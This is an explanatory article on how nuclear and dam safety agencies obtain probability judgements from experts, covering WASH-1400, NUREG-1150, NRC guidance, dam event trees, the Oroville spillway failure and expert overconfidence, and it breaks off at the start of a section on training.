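# Expert elicitation for critical infrastructure risk assessment and its use in policy

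## Why infrastructure risk assessments ask experts for probabilities

Expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for obtaining judgements, usually probabilities, from specialists. Engineers and regulators use it when they need to estimate the probability of a failure that has happened too rarely to calculate from past cases, such as a reactor core melt or a major dam breach. The method began in nuclear safety and has since spread to other infrastructure. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok had experts estimate how likely dikes along the Dutch Rhine are to fail, because engineers often suspected that the legally required models overestimated the probability of failure.

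Nuclear power shows why a risk assessment might need expert judgement. In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed the yearly chance that a commercial reactor's core would melt, but no such core ever had. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) put experience with the largest commercial reactors at about 300 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. If melts occur at random with a steady frequency f per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−fT), which is about 5% for f = 1/100 and T = 300. The record therefore makes frequencies much above one in 100 hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the frequency is any lower than that. At one in 100, a fleet of 100 reactors would still melt one core a year on average. Showing in the same way that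 the frequency is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt. The analysts instead had to calculate the frequency from simplified models, engineering opinion and, where those were not enough, personal judgement.

### How a risk model turns judgements into a frequency

A probabilistic risk assessment models how often a system fails, and with what harm, from the probabilities of its parts failing and of other events. An analyst might start from a loss-of-coolant accident, which is a break in a reactor's cooling circuit, and draw an event tree, a diagram that splits the accident into successive steps, each with a probability given the steps before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, that the emergency pumps fail in one break out of 100, causing a melt, and that the containment building leaks after one such melt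 in ten. The release frequency is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or one release per million reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of a release.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of two open valves side by side in a pipe system. Both must close before the flow stops, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of closing. This is correct only if the valves fail independently. If one careless maintenance job affected both, the true probability of both closing would be far higher.

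Some inputs to a risk assessment come from operating records. For the rest, the analyst needs a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief. Lewis and colleagues defended the practice by pointing to horse racing, where the closing odds are the bettors' subjective probabilities and agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. But bettors see thousands of races finish, so the comparison overstates the case for reactor engineers' estimates. The group partly conceded this. It thought major errors were most likely where there is no experience at all, and gave the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel as an example.

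Any such number involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a given pump starts on a given day, and more study will not remove it. Elicitation mostly deals with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing whether that pump fails once in 100 tries or once in 1,000. More tests would narrow it.

Experts express their uncertainty as quantiles, usually the 5%, 50% and 95%. A quantile is a value below which the expert puts a stated share of probability. An engineer who gives 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for the yearly frequency of a pipe failure is 90% sure that the frequency lies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The middle value is the median, which is easy to mistake for the mean. If the engineer's beliefs follow a log-normal distribution, the skewed curve that risk analysts commonly assume, the mean is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times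 the median, because the high values raise it.

An expert is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things turn out as stated. If an expert gives 100 ranges and is 90% sure that each contains the true value, about 90 of them should contain it. If only 60 do, the ranges were too narrow and the expert is overconfident.

### What sets elicitation apart from other ways of asking

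NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, the current US text, uses "elicitation" only for judgement obtained through a formal, structured process. This excludes opinion surveys, which measure how views are spread through a population, including people who know little about the subject. In an elicitation, analysts choose a few people for their knowledge, give them the same evidence, and ask about a quantity that somebody could in principle observe.

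In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke explain that expert elicitation suits questions that researchers cannot or will not answer by direct measurement, but on which relevant scientific expertise exists. The speed of light does not qualify because physicists have measured it, and the existence of God does not because there is no relevant scientific expertise. The toxicity of a substance to humans does qualify, since researchers will not poison people to measure it but have measurements on other species. So does how much a toxic plume has spread 50 km from its source, which they cannot practically measure, although they can at 1 km.

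An advisory committee debates until it reaches a joint recommendation, which often includes a judgment about what society should accept. Experts in an elicitation estimate only the uncertain quantity, and many designs record each expert's numbers separately, which preserves any disagreement. Goossens and Cooke think that regulators cannot avoid disagreement by looking for disinterested experts, because experts have "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations" and would differ even without them. A regulator who follows a single expert can therefore be accused of favouring whoever likes that expert's view. Goossens and Cooke recommend that the interested parties accept the method for selecting experts and combining their judgments before seeing the results.

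A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked against whether it rained, but an estimate of core-melt frequency is much harder to check against experience. A century without a melt at one plant fits a frequency of 10⁻³ per year almost as well as one of 10⁻⁵. Analysts who want to check their experts therefore have to do it indirectly, for instance with seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know.

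### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Before the 1970s, engineers used fault trees mainly to compare one design with another. They had too little data to calculate overall probabilities, according to a history published by the American Nuclear Society. The Atomic Energy Commission, NRC's predecessor, wanted those probabilities. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) reports that the commission's officials hoped to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. In 1972 the agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Rasmussen's plan to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, using fault trees and more powerful computers. The work took some 70 person-years, cost $4 million and filled nine volumes, according to *Lee's Loss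 Prevention in the Process Industries*. NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

Goossens and Cooke call the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, the first study to use expert judgements extensively. Rasmussen's team supplied judgements for individual steps in the accident sequences rather than guessing the chance of a core melt outright. Readers had great trouble telling which numbers were data, which were calculations and which were opinion. In July 1977, after a senior congressman wrote to express misgivings about the study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

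The group's harshest passage concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods in a boiling-water reactor would fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the probability is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in 100 also makes the neighbouring rods fail, it is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these two figures, a factor of a million apart, as bounds and took the square root of their product, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They noted that an ordinary average of the same bounds gives around 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times higher.

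They also pointed to better evidence. NRC staff knew of one shutdown system, at a German reactor, that was found inoperable during a test. One failure in 659 reactor-years gives a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be unavailable on roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵ of the occasions when operators needed it. That is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate, a smaller error than its weak method would suggest, though the comparison rests on a single event.

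Lewis's group found the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and wanted NRC to use it more. It judged subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate" as long as analysts identified them clearly. It could not tell whether the melt probability was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error band, a factor of five, was too small. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had misstated the risk but was sure he had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

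The industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), disputed part of this. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the estimates were too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were probably quite pessimistic. According to the journal paper *WASH-1400* (1981), EPRI also held that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. Both sides therefore agreed that any fault in the error bounds was that they were too narrow, but neither had observed a core melt that could show by how much.

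The NRC sided with Lewis, and in January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing all of the agency's endorsement of the study's executive summary. The agency also no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. When the study was published, the agency's press release had put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The NRC still let staff use the study's estimates to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

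Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400's absolute numbers had been discredited, but its relative rankings proved useful. It had ranked small loss-of-coolant accidents and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The official investigations recommended that NRC make more use of probabilistic risk assessment.

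More than one study relied on undocumented judgement. Britain's Canvey Island study of 1978 covered the oil, gas and chemical installations around an island in the Thames Estuary and was the first extensive risk assessment of chemical plants. Goossens and Cooke report that most of its data came from expert judgement. Some undocumented numbers also stayed in use. EPRI found that most risk assessments gave a safety valve a 0.1 chance of failing to close again after releasing liquid. That value came from somebody's judgement after a review of the data, and EPRI could not find the supporting documents.

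### NUREG-1150 and the first designed procedure

The reassessment of WASH-1400 took until December 1990. The resulting NRC report, *Severe Accident Risks*, better known as NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of five American plants of different designs. A first draft in 1987 drew 55 sets of comments totaling about 800 pages, and the team later advised everyone to stop using the draft's results. The abstract of *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* attributes the new elicitation process to criticisms from Lewis and from a committee that reviewed the draft.

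Seven panels of three to ten people, about fifty experts in all, took on 28 issues that the team expected to matter most to risk and for which it had no widely accepted data. One panel judged whether an overheated pipe would give way before the reactor vessel did, and another the pressure at which a containment building would fail. Each panel went through the same sequence:

1. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers.
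2. Staff, outside researchers and plant representatives presented the evidence, sometimes over several days, and suggested ways to break each issue into parts.
3. The experts went away for one to four months to do their own analyses.
4. They met again to explain their methods to one another, but kept their numbers to themselves, because people drift towards a group's view without noticing.
5. Each expert then gave probabilities in private, usually to two interviewers, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the subject.
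6. Staff averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and each expert checked the record of his or her own.

The last step, combining several experts' distributions into one, is called pooling. The computer then repeatedly drew values from the distributions and ran them through the whole risk model, producing a distribution for the core-damage frequency with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This was the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that WASH-1400 had lacked. Critics could now look up who had sat on a panel, what they had assumed and how much they had disagreed. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list diversity of opinion, training against bias and complete documentation among the principles behind the design.

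The study had limitations. It used the almanac questions only for practice and gave every expert equal weight regardless of their answers. Equal weighting had performed best in some studies, but other researchers later disputed that finding. Ten of the panellists worked at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the study's main contractors. The analysts admitted that they could not properly quantify sabotage, some kinds of operator error or the quality of a plant's management. They also printed a warning beside results at or below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, where an accident nobody had modelled could easily contribute more than all the modelled accidents combined.

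NRC therefore wrote that NUREG-1150 was not the sole basis for regulatory decisions, much as it had limited the use of WASH-1400 eleven years earlier. The experts' judgments had become easier to check, but nobody had yet shown that they were right. Since then, the field has studied how to obtain good numbers from experts and what a government may decide based on them.

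## Deciding whether to elicit, and writing the questions

An elicitation on the scale of NUREG-1150 occupies dozens of specialists for months, so a regulator has to decide which questions justify that effort. For years the NRC had written elicitation procedures only for particular subjects, mainly earthquakes and nuclear waste burial. In 2011 its commissioners told the staff to write general guidance. The staff tested a draft in three projects, released an early version in 2016 and published the final version, NUREG-2255, in November 2024.

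### When elicitation is justified

NRC sets three conditions for elicitation. There must be a decision to make, or a model to build in support of one. The available information must be sparse or uncertain, for instance because specialists disagree about whether the data apply, or because several models fit the data equally well. And the improvement in the decision must be worth the money and time. Even when all three conditions hold, NRC does not require elicitation, and it advises against eliciting where analysts could handle the uncertainty by calculation or where a field has too few specialists for a representative panel.

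If researchers can collect data that would inform the decision, NRC wants them to do that first, and it warns against choosing elicitation just to save money. Sometimes collecting the data is impractical. One of the three trial projects needed the rate at which certain closed valves, which separate a reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit from weaker pipes, develop a large internal leak. This happens at most about once in 100 million hours of service per valve, so a test of 1,000 valves would take about 11 years or more, on average, to produce one failure. Another trial project concerned electrical circuits damaged by fire. Laboratories had already burned cables, so the panel had test results for some types of circuit and had to rely on judgment for the others.

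Many assessments mix the two sources in this way. In its slides, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which runs many of the country's dams and levees, recommends field data on failed components for motors and pumps. The Corps has few such data outside its hydropower plants. It often turns to experts for dams and levees, where data are poor and it is hard to define when a structure has failed.

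NRC is stricter about licence reviews. If a company's licence application does not show how reliable the reactor's automatic shutdown system is, NRC tells its staff to send the company a "Request for Additional Information" rather than convene a panel, especially for the most critical systems. Otherwise the agency would be supplying evidence that the applicant should have produced. Nor should a reviewer elicit judgements to make up for knowledge that colleagues or outsiders already have, because elicitation is meant for gaps in what a whole field knows.

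NRC places outside the scope of its guidance the question of how a regulator should weigh a panel's estimate against tests, operating records and calculations. A partial answer is to treat the panel's distribution as a starting point and update it statistically with the operating record, but this works only if the experts had not already used that record. Under NRC's procedure, the project team gives them all the relevant data beforehand, so updating would often count the same evidence twice. NRC also admits that it has not settled when analysts may give one expert more weight than another, and that much of its practical advice rests on only three trial projects.

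### Ten steps, and how much effort to spend on them

NRC's procedure has ten steps:

1. Define the elicitation. The team names the decision, splits the problem into questions and sets the boundary conditions, which are the assumptions behind every answer.
2. Form the panel.
3. Write a project plan, including what would follow from a wrong result.
4. Assemble the data and send them to all the experts, preferably a month before the first workshop.
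5. Go through the questions with the experts until everyone understands them in the same way.
6. Train the experts and try out the procedure on one or more questions.
7. Elicit the judgements. The experts examine the evidence in one workshop without offering estimates, then give and defend their own estimates in another.
8. Combine the judgements into a distribution, and let the experts challenge it in a third workshop.
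9. Document the process, including the data that the experts rejected and how long the result should stay valid.
10. Have independent reviewers follow the work. Despite its number, this step runs alongside the other nine.

NRC wants all ten steps done at any budget but lets the team vary the effort in each, whereas the SSHAC process for earthquake hazard grades elicitations by numbered levels. The effort depends on how much the issue matters for safety, how many technical fields it spans and how strongly specialists disagree. A team can compile the data itself or commission new experiments, and it can interview experts by video or hold three or more workshops in person. More effort is not always better, because experts can take in only so much. NRC found that workshops became hard to manage with more than six or seven experts giving estimates, and it limits a session to three consecutive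 days.

The trial projects varied widely in effort. The fire project held three workshops and two extra meetings, and three reviewers followed it throughout. It had first settled on 13 circuit arrangements through a ranking exercise, in which specialists list the physical processes that might matter and sort them by importance. The valve project replaced the first workshop with video interviews, held a single group meeting, and appointed no formal reviewer. One of the guidance's own writers reviewed it informally, so the review had little independence. The valve project's experts received important design information only about a week before their interviews, because the plant had to approve its release.

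### Writing a question that has one answer

According to NRC, probably the biggest challenge in elicitation is getting all the experts to understand a question in the same way. It helps to ask about something that a person could in principle observe. If a model uses the formula y = a × b², experts may have no intuition about a or b, which may only be numbers chosen to make the curve fit. NRC advises asking for y under stated conditions and working back to a and b afterwards.

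Analysts can check a draft question with the clairvoyance test by considering whether someone who knows everything that will ever happen, but cannot read the questioner's mind, could answer it with a single number. "How likely is a serious valve leak?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which valves, how large a leak, over what period, and whether the reactor is running. A better question, invented here for illustration, is "In one million years of service by valves of this type, with the reactor at power, how many leaks will exceed 100 gallons per minute?" It is still unclear whether a leak found and fixed during a routine test counts.

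This problem came up repeatedly in the trial projects. In the one on human error, the team asked how likely condition X, if it happened, was to lead to consequence Y. Several experts instead answered how often X happens. The team explained the difference at the start of the first workshop and again afterwards, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the workshop leader left that answer out of the result.

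Such a slip can cause a large error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X happens in one year out of 100 and leads to Y half the time. The chance of Y through this route is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 a year. If an expert writes 0.01 instead of 0.5, the result is 0.0001, which is fifty times too low. The mistake is easy to miss because 0.01 looks like an ordinary probability on the form.

Familiar terms also caused confusion. The valve project's questions used the term "common cause failure", meaning that two valves fail for the same reason. Everyone in the field uses the phrase, so nobody noticed that the experts meant different things by it until they presented their estimates to one another. The leader told them to adopt the definition in the risk model that would use their estimates. On the project's worksheet, the hole size in one column did not match the leakage rate in another, although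 the team had tested the form. NRC now recommends defining every field on the worksheet and rehearsing the form in a simulated session with the experts.

### A study with 1,920 questions

In the 1990s, NRC and the European Commission set up a joint project to elicit inputs for the computer codes they used to estimate the harm from a release of radioactive material, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe. The codes needed hundreds of inputs, and in earlier uncertainty studies the people who wrote the codes had mostly supplied the ranges themselves. The joint project asked specialists in each subject instead. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) lists eight panels with 1,920 questions between them. The panel on how the wind spreads a plume had 77 questions, and the panel on radiation from material lying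 on the ground had 505. Each answer consisted of three quantiles, so an expert on the second panel had to give up to 1,515 numbers. Panel members had six to ten weeks to prepare their answers.

The project asked only for physical quantities that somebody could, at least hypothetically, measure in an experiment. Experts therefore did not need to know the codes, and those who thought a formula was wrong could still take part. Goossens and Cooke describe in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* how the project tested the draft questions in dry runs with other specialists, to check whether the questions passed the clairvoyance test and whether there were too many to answer. At the first meeting, the panel members discussed the questions and conditions, and the staff changed some of them.

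Early deaths from radiation show how the approach worked. The codes calculate a person's risk of death as R = 1 − e^(−H), where H = ln 2 × (D/D₅₀)^γ. D is the dose, D₅₀ is the dose that kills half of those exposed, and γ sets how steeply the risk rises with dose. An expert may have a view about D₅₀, but nobody can measure γ directly. The project therefore asked experts for the doses that would kill 10%, 50% and 90% of people, and for the threshold dose below which nobody would die.

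Doses are measured in grays (joules of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of body). Suppose an expert says that 2.4 grays would kill 10% and 3.4 grays would kill half. Putting R = 0.1 into the formula gives (2.4/3.4)^γ = 0.152, so γ is about 5.4. The formula then predicts that 4.2 grays would kill 90%. If the expert's own answer is 6 grays, the analysts learn that the formula does not fit what the expert believes, which a direct question about γ would not have revealed. But they also have no value of γ that reproduces all three answers. Asking about observable quantities improves the questions but adds a calculation that can distort the answers.

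The conditions in each question needed as much care as the quantities. One question asked how fast iodine settles on a meadow in a wind of 5 metres per second. The project told the experts to allow within their ranges for anything the question left unspecified, such as humidity and chemical reactions. For questions involving rain, it told them to assume that rain was falling over the whole area. On the panel for crops and soil, experts gave their uncertainty about the average uptake of a radioactive element and left out the variation around that average. If a question does not make this clear, some experts may report only epistemic uncertainty while others add the natural variation, and their answers would not be comparable.

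The project did not always keep to its principle. Sixty-two questions were about the dose an organ receives per unit of radioactive material swallowed or inhaled, which the codes needed but nobody can normally measure. The project dropped hereditary effects, however, because there was no adequate way to judge their likely size.

Even clear questions sometimes produced wide uncertainty ranges. For the dose that kills half of adults when delivered quickly, the panel's combined 5% and 95% quantiles were 2.2 and 4.5 grays, a factor of two apart. For the speed at which iodine settles on the meadow, they were 0.0095 and 20.8 centimetres per second, a factor of about 2,200. Part of the iodine range's width came from giving every expert equal weight when their answers differed. Much of it reflected real ignorance, since the experts used a wide variety of models and were individually unsure.

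The project also shows why teams should work out beforehand which answers will matter. It had used earlier studies to pick inputs with a large effect on the results, but the European analysts' final calculation still varied only 186 model parameters, partly because they were short of computing power.

### Splitting a dam failure into questions

Dam engineers also ask about one definable event at a time. Their main guide in the United States is *Best Practices in Dam and Levee Safety Risk Analysis* (2019), by the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the West, and the Army Corps of Engineers. The two agencies wrote the manual for internal use, but others rely on it. *Risk Analysis* (2020), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses non-federal hydropower dams, refers readers to the manual for the current state of the practice. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's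 *Dam Safety Program*, Reclamation made risk analysis its main support for dam safety decisions in the mid-1990s, and the Corps adopted it after levees failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

Internal erosion is among the main reasons for using judgement. Water seeping through an earth dam can carry soil away, enlarge its own path and eventually open a breach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019), a chapter of the manual, cites a survey of large dams in which internal erosion caused about half of the failures during operation. Engineers cannot fully analyse internal erosion with formulas, but they can draw an event tree for it and judge each step.

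The table gives a worked example of a simplified tree for a flood-control dam whose reservoir is usually low. The probabilities are illustrative and don't describe a real dam.

| Question, given that everything above it has happened | Probability | Running product | Probability if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reservoir reach a stated high level in a given year? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (not doubled) |
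| Does a continuous crack or loose layer run through the dam at that level? | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Does water in the flaw start to carry soil away? | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Can the soil escape, because no filter layer traps it? | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 1.0 |
| Does the channel stay open and keep growing? | 0.3 | 0.000075 | 0.6 |
| Do the operators fail to stop it before the dam breaches? | 0.4 | 0.00003 | 0.8 |

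The result is 3 in 100,000 a year. An analyst can take the first probability from records of water levels and floods, but a team has to judge the other five. If the team was too optimistic by a factor of two on all five, the true figure is 2⁵, or 32, times higher, which is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If each answer is equally likely to be twice too high or twice too low, independently of the others, many of the errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about five. But the same people usually answer all the questions from the same drawings, so it is hard to rule out that they were too optimistic throughout.

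The table has one question about whether the channel keeps growing, but the Bureau of Reclamation's manual has three: whether the soil above holds up as a roof, whether the upstream part of the dam fails to restrict the flow, and whether it fails to supply material that plugs the hole. A team that answers 0.67 to each gets a combined probability of 0.3, as in the table, while a team that answers 0.9 to each gets 0.73. Splitting a question makes people consider each mechanism, but it can also change the combined probability when nobody has learned anything new about the dam.

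The right way to split a failure into events also depends on the evidence. Reclamation usually separates "a flaw exists" from "erosion starts" for flood-control dams that have never been nearly full, because whether a flaw exists may be the main unknown. An analyst who starts from historical failure rates combines the two events, because nobody knows how many dams contain flaws that never eroded. Reclamation considers the start of erosion the hardest event to estimate and arguably the most important.

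Every question should specify the water level. The reservoir behind an irrigation dam may fill nearly every year, in which case the first probability is about 1 and the same tree gives 3 in 10,000. The dam's past performance at that level matters too. In the survey, nearly all the internal erosion failures through embankments happened when the reservoir was within a metre of its record level or above it. "Does erosion start?" is therefore a different question at a level the dam has withstood fifty times than at one it has never reached.

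### Team estimates, words and limits

A dam's risk team first writes down how the dam might fail. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* calls for a complete description of each failure mode, so that the team shares one understanding, later readers can tell what the team meant, and someone can build an event tree from it. "Internal erosion along the pipe" is too brief, so the team has to describe where the erosion begins, where the soil goes, how the channel grows, who might notice and how the dam breaches.

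The team then goes through the tree, using tables of conditions that make each event more or less likely. For example, a steep step in the rock beneath the dam makes cracking more likely, and a well-built filter makes soil less likely to escape. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Risk Management* describes exercises ranging from a screening by one engineer, whose work a colleague reviews, to a session with a facilitator and staff from the dam. The staff know things that drawings omit, such as how quickly somebody could reach a valve at night. But when a team settles each number in the same room, its members can't make their estimates privately, as the NUREG-1150 experts did.

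Engineers often find it easier to call an event "unlikely" than to give it a probability. NRC warns that the same word can mean very different things to different people, and even to one person in different contexts. Reclamation's teams have dealt with this by assigning each term a fixed probability: 0.999 for "virtually certain", 0.99 for "very likely", 0.9 for "likely", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "unlikely", 0.01 for "very unlikely" and 0.001 for "virtually impossible".

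The scale gives a team a common starting point and discourages spurious decimals, but it is coarse. Moving one answer from "unlikely" to "neutral" makes the final frequency five times higher, and moving one from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" makes it ten times higher. The scale also allows absurdly low results, because three events at its lowest value, 0.001, multiply to one in a billion. As with the control rods in WASH-1400, a team can produce such a result by treating linked events as independent. Poorly compacted soil, for example, makes a flaw more likely and also makes erosion more likely to start and to continue.

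The agencies do not treat the results as exact. In its *Preface* to the manual, the Bureau of Reclamation defines risk as the likelihood of a bad outcome multiplied by its consequences, and cautions that its methods do not give accurate or precise numbers. It considers the numbers less important than knowing which failure modes contribute most to the risk, and why.

Even so, the estimates have to be compared with a benchmark. Under Reclamation's 2011 public protection guidelines, the case for action grows stronger once a dam's failure probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, or once the expected loss of life exceeds 0.001 deaths a year. The Corps uses similar limits. The tree above gives a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 a year, about a third of the first limit, and it stays within the second as long as a breach would kill no more than about 33 people. If the five judged answers are doubled,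 the failure probability is nearly ten times the first limit, and a breach that killed two people would exceed the second. The problem is less serious because Reclamation uses these limits to judge how strong the case for repairs is, not as a pass mark. But a modest, undetectable bias in five answers could still move a dam down the queue for repairs.

### The failure mode missing from the list

Careful wording doesn't help if nobody asks the question. In February 2017, part of the concrete chute of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States, broke up while operators were releasing water. They cut the flow to limit the damage, and the reservoir rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the bare hillside below, back towards the spillway's crest. Officials feared that the crest would collapse and ordered about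 188,000 people to leave. The dam and the crest held, but the response and repairs cost about $1.1 billion.

An independent forensic team concluded in January 2018 that fast-flowing water had most likely entered through cracks and joints in the chute, built up pressure underneath and lifted a section of slab. The flow then tore away the exposed weak rock. Cracks had appeared along the drains beneath the chute soon after it was built, and people came to regard them as normal. In nearly fifty years of inspections and reviews, including formal analyses of how the dam might fail, nobody had recognised how serious the weakness was.

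Dam engineers already knew about this mechanism. USACE's *Typical Event Tree Database* includes an event tree for it, under the name "slab jacking". The reviewers at Oroville had given more attention to the dam than to the structures around it, and the forensic team wanted future reviews to cover events that cause great harm without releasing the reservoir. The team also called for a critical review of failure mode analysis, which it thought handled complex systems poorly.

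Leaving a failure mode off the list in a risk assessment implicitly sets its probability to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team puts the chance of failure from internal erosion at 3 in 100,000 a year and overlooks a spillway failure with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The true total is about 34 times the team's figure, and improving the internal erosion estimate would make no noticeable difference. NRC accepts that a panel often cannot take on every relevant issue, and it makes the project team responsible for deciding what to do about those left out. The team can do this only for issues that somebody has thought of.

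## Choosing, training and questioning the experts

The most eminent specialists in a field may not be the best people to answer a team's questions. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the research on choosing experts and found no link between a person's credentials, or recommendations from colleagues, and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts. An expert has to know the subject and also know the limits of that knowledge, and a distinguished career is better evidence of the first skill than of the second.

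### Whom to put on the panel

NRC nevertheless wants recognised leaders on its panels, because it uses elicitation to represent the range of views in a technical community. Someone who knows the rival camps and their evidence can help with that even if their own forecasts are mediocre. Hanea and colleagues care more about the accuracy of the combined answer, so they recruit for variety in knowledge, experience, age and gender, which they treat as stand-ins for different ways of thinking. The two aims often lead to similar panels, but they differ over someone like a capable junior engineer, who may improve the average yet adds little authority when a regulator has to defend the number.

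Variety also affects how many experts a team needs. Suppose each expert's estimate has a typical error of 1 unit, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ because they read the same papers. Averaging n experts' estimates leaves a typical error of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.5, five experts reduce the error to 0.77 and twelve reduce it to 0.74, but no number of experts reduces it below 0.71. With ρ = 0.2, five experts reduce it to 0.60. The simulations and experiments that Hanea and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. With fewer than five experts, one odd answer can swing the average, and beyond twelve each extra person adds very little. Current advice is to use between four and ten, and to recruit a few more in case some drop out.

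A small panel can't always cover every discipline. NRC's trial project on leaking valves needed people who understood risk models, valve leaks, motor-driven valves under extreme conditions, and pipes under too much pressure. The six experts could skip questions outside their fields, but they answered nearly all of them, and at the end they rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. The project team and its reviewer did not find this very effective, and the project's report listed it as a possible source of bias. NRC has discussed restricting each expert to their own field but has not tried it. With six people and four fields, that might have left only one or two to answer each question.

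NRC tells experts to speak for themselves, not for their employers, and to disclose any possible conflict of interest. It excludes people whom a licence holder or applicant employs or substantially supports, unless nobody else has their knowledge. This exception matters for infrastructure because the people who know a particular pump or dam best often work for its owner. NRC's older advice on nuclear waste also said that an expert might have a conflict if no evidence could change their professional opinion, though such fixed opinions are much harder to detect than financial ties.

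Experts on an NRC panel must also agree to have their names published with their judgements. *Staff Requirements*, written in 1995 by the agency's secretary, Hoyle, called this willingness an important criterion for taking part. Publishing names lets readers look for conflicts of interest and see who holds an unusual view. But an engineer may hesitate to give a number that would embarrass an employer. For *Prioritization of hazards for risk and resilience management*, researchers working around the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, promised anonymity so that people could answer without fear of criticism. A team can also hide the experts' names from one another while they estimate, then publish the names in the report.

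Whatever criteria a team uses to choose experts, it gets only those who accept. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, describes a 2017 elicitation for Australia's Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type the country would lose in service. The department invited 113 people, 34 of them women. Twenty-three people agreed, including two women, and 20 finished.

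### How often the truth falls outside an expert's range

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for health-care decisions, describes two of the most common errors people make when estimating uncertain quantities. Availability is judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. An engineer who has just investigated a burst pipe, for instance, will probably overestimate how often pipes burst. Anchoring is fixing on an initial value and adjusting too little from it. Experts may also favour evidence that supports what they already believe or hope. All these habits can make them overconfident.

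The Australian study shows how large the problem can be. The experts received 17 questions the department needed answered and 15 seed questions, mostly about past events. The team later dropped one seed question because it duplicated another. The emailed spreadsheet included links to the sources of the answers, with an instruction not to open them. Some experts misread the instruction and followed the links, and others already knew the answers. Hemming and colleagues therefore excluded 11 of the 20 experts and scored the other nine on the remaining 14 seed questions.

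The median expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for only 5 of the 14 questions, or 36%. If the ranges had been accurate 90% ranges and the questions independent, the chance of five or fewer containing the true value would have been about one in 800,000. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the expert's best estimate, a range that contains the truth 36% of the time must be about 3.5 times wider to contain it 90% of the time. Many infrastructure risks span powers of ten, so an engineer who gives a failure rate to within a factor of ten either way would need to widen that to a factor of about 3,000.

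When Hemming and colleagues averaged the nine experts' distributions with equal weights, the combined 90% ranges contained the truth for 13 of the 14 questions. This improvement came with a loss of precision. On average, the combined range covered 63% of the span between the panel's lowest and highest values, while the median expert's covered 31%. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well, although the best performer had not supplied those details. The sample was small, with nine people answering questions related to one aircraft, but Hemming and colleagues note that two earlier sets of engineering results showed similar overconfidence.

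### What training can fix

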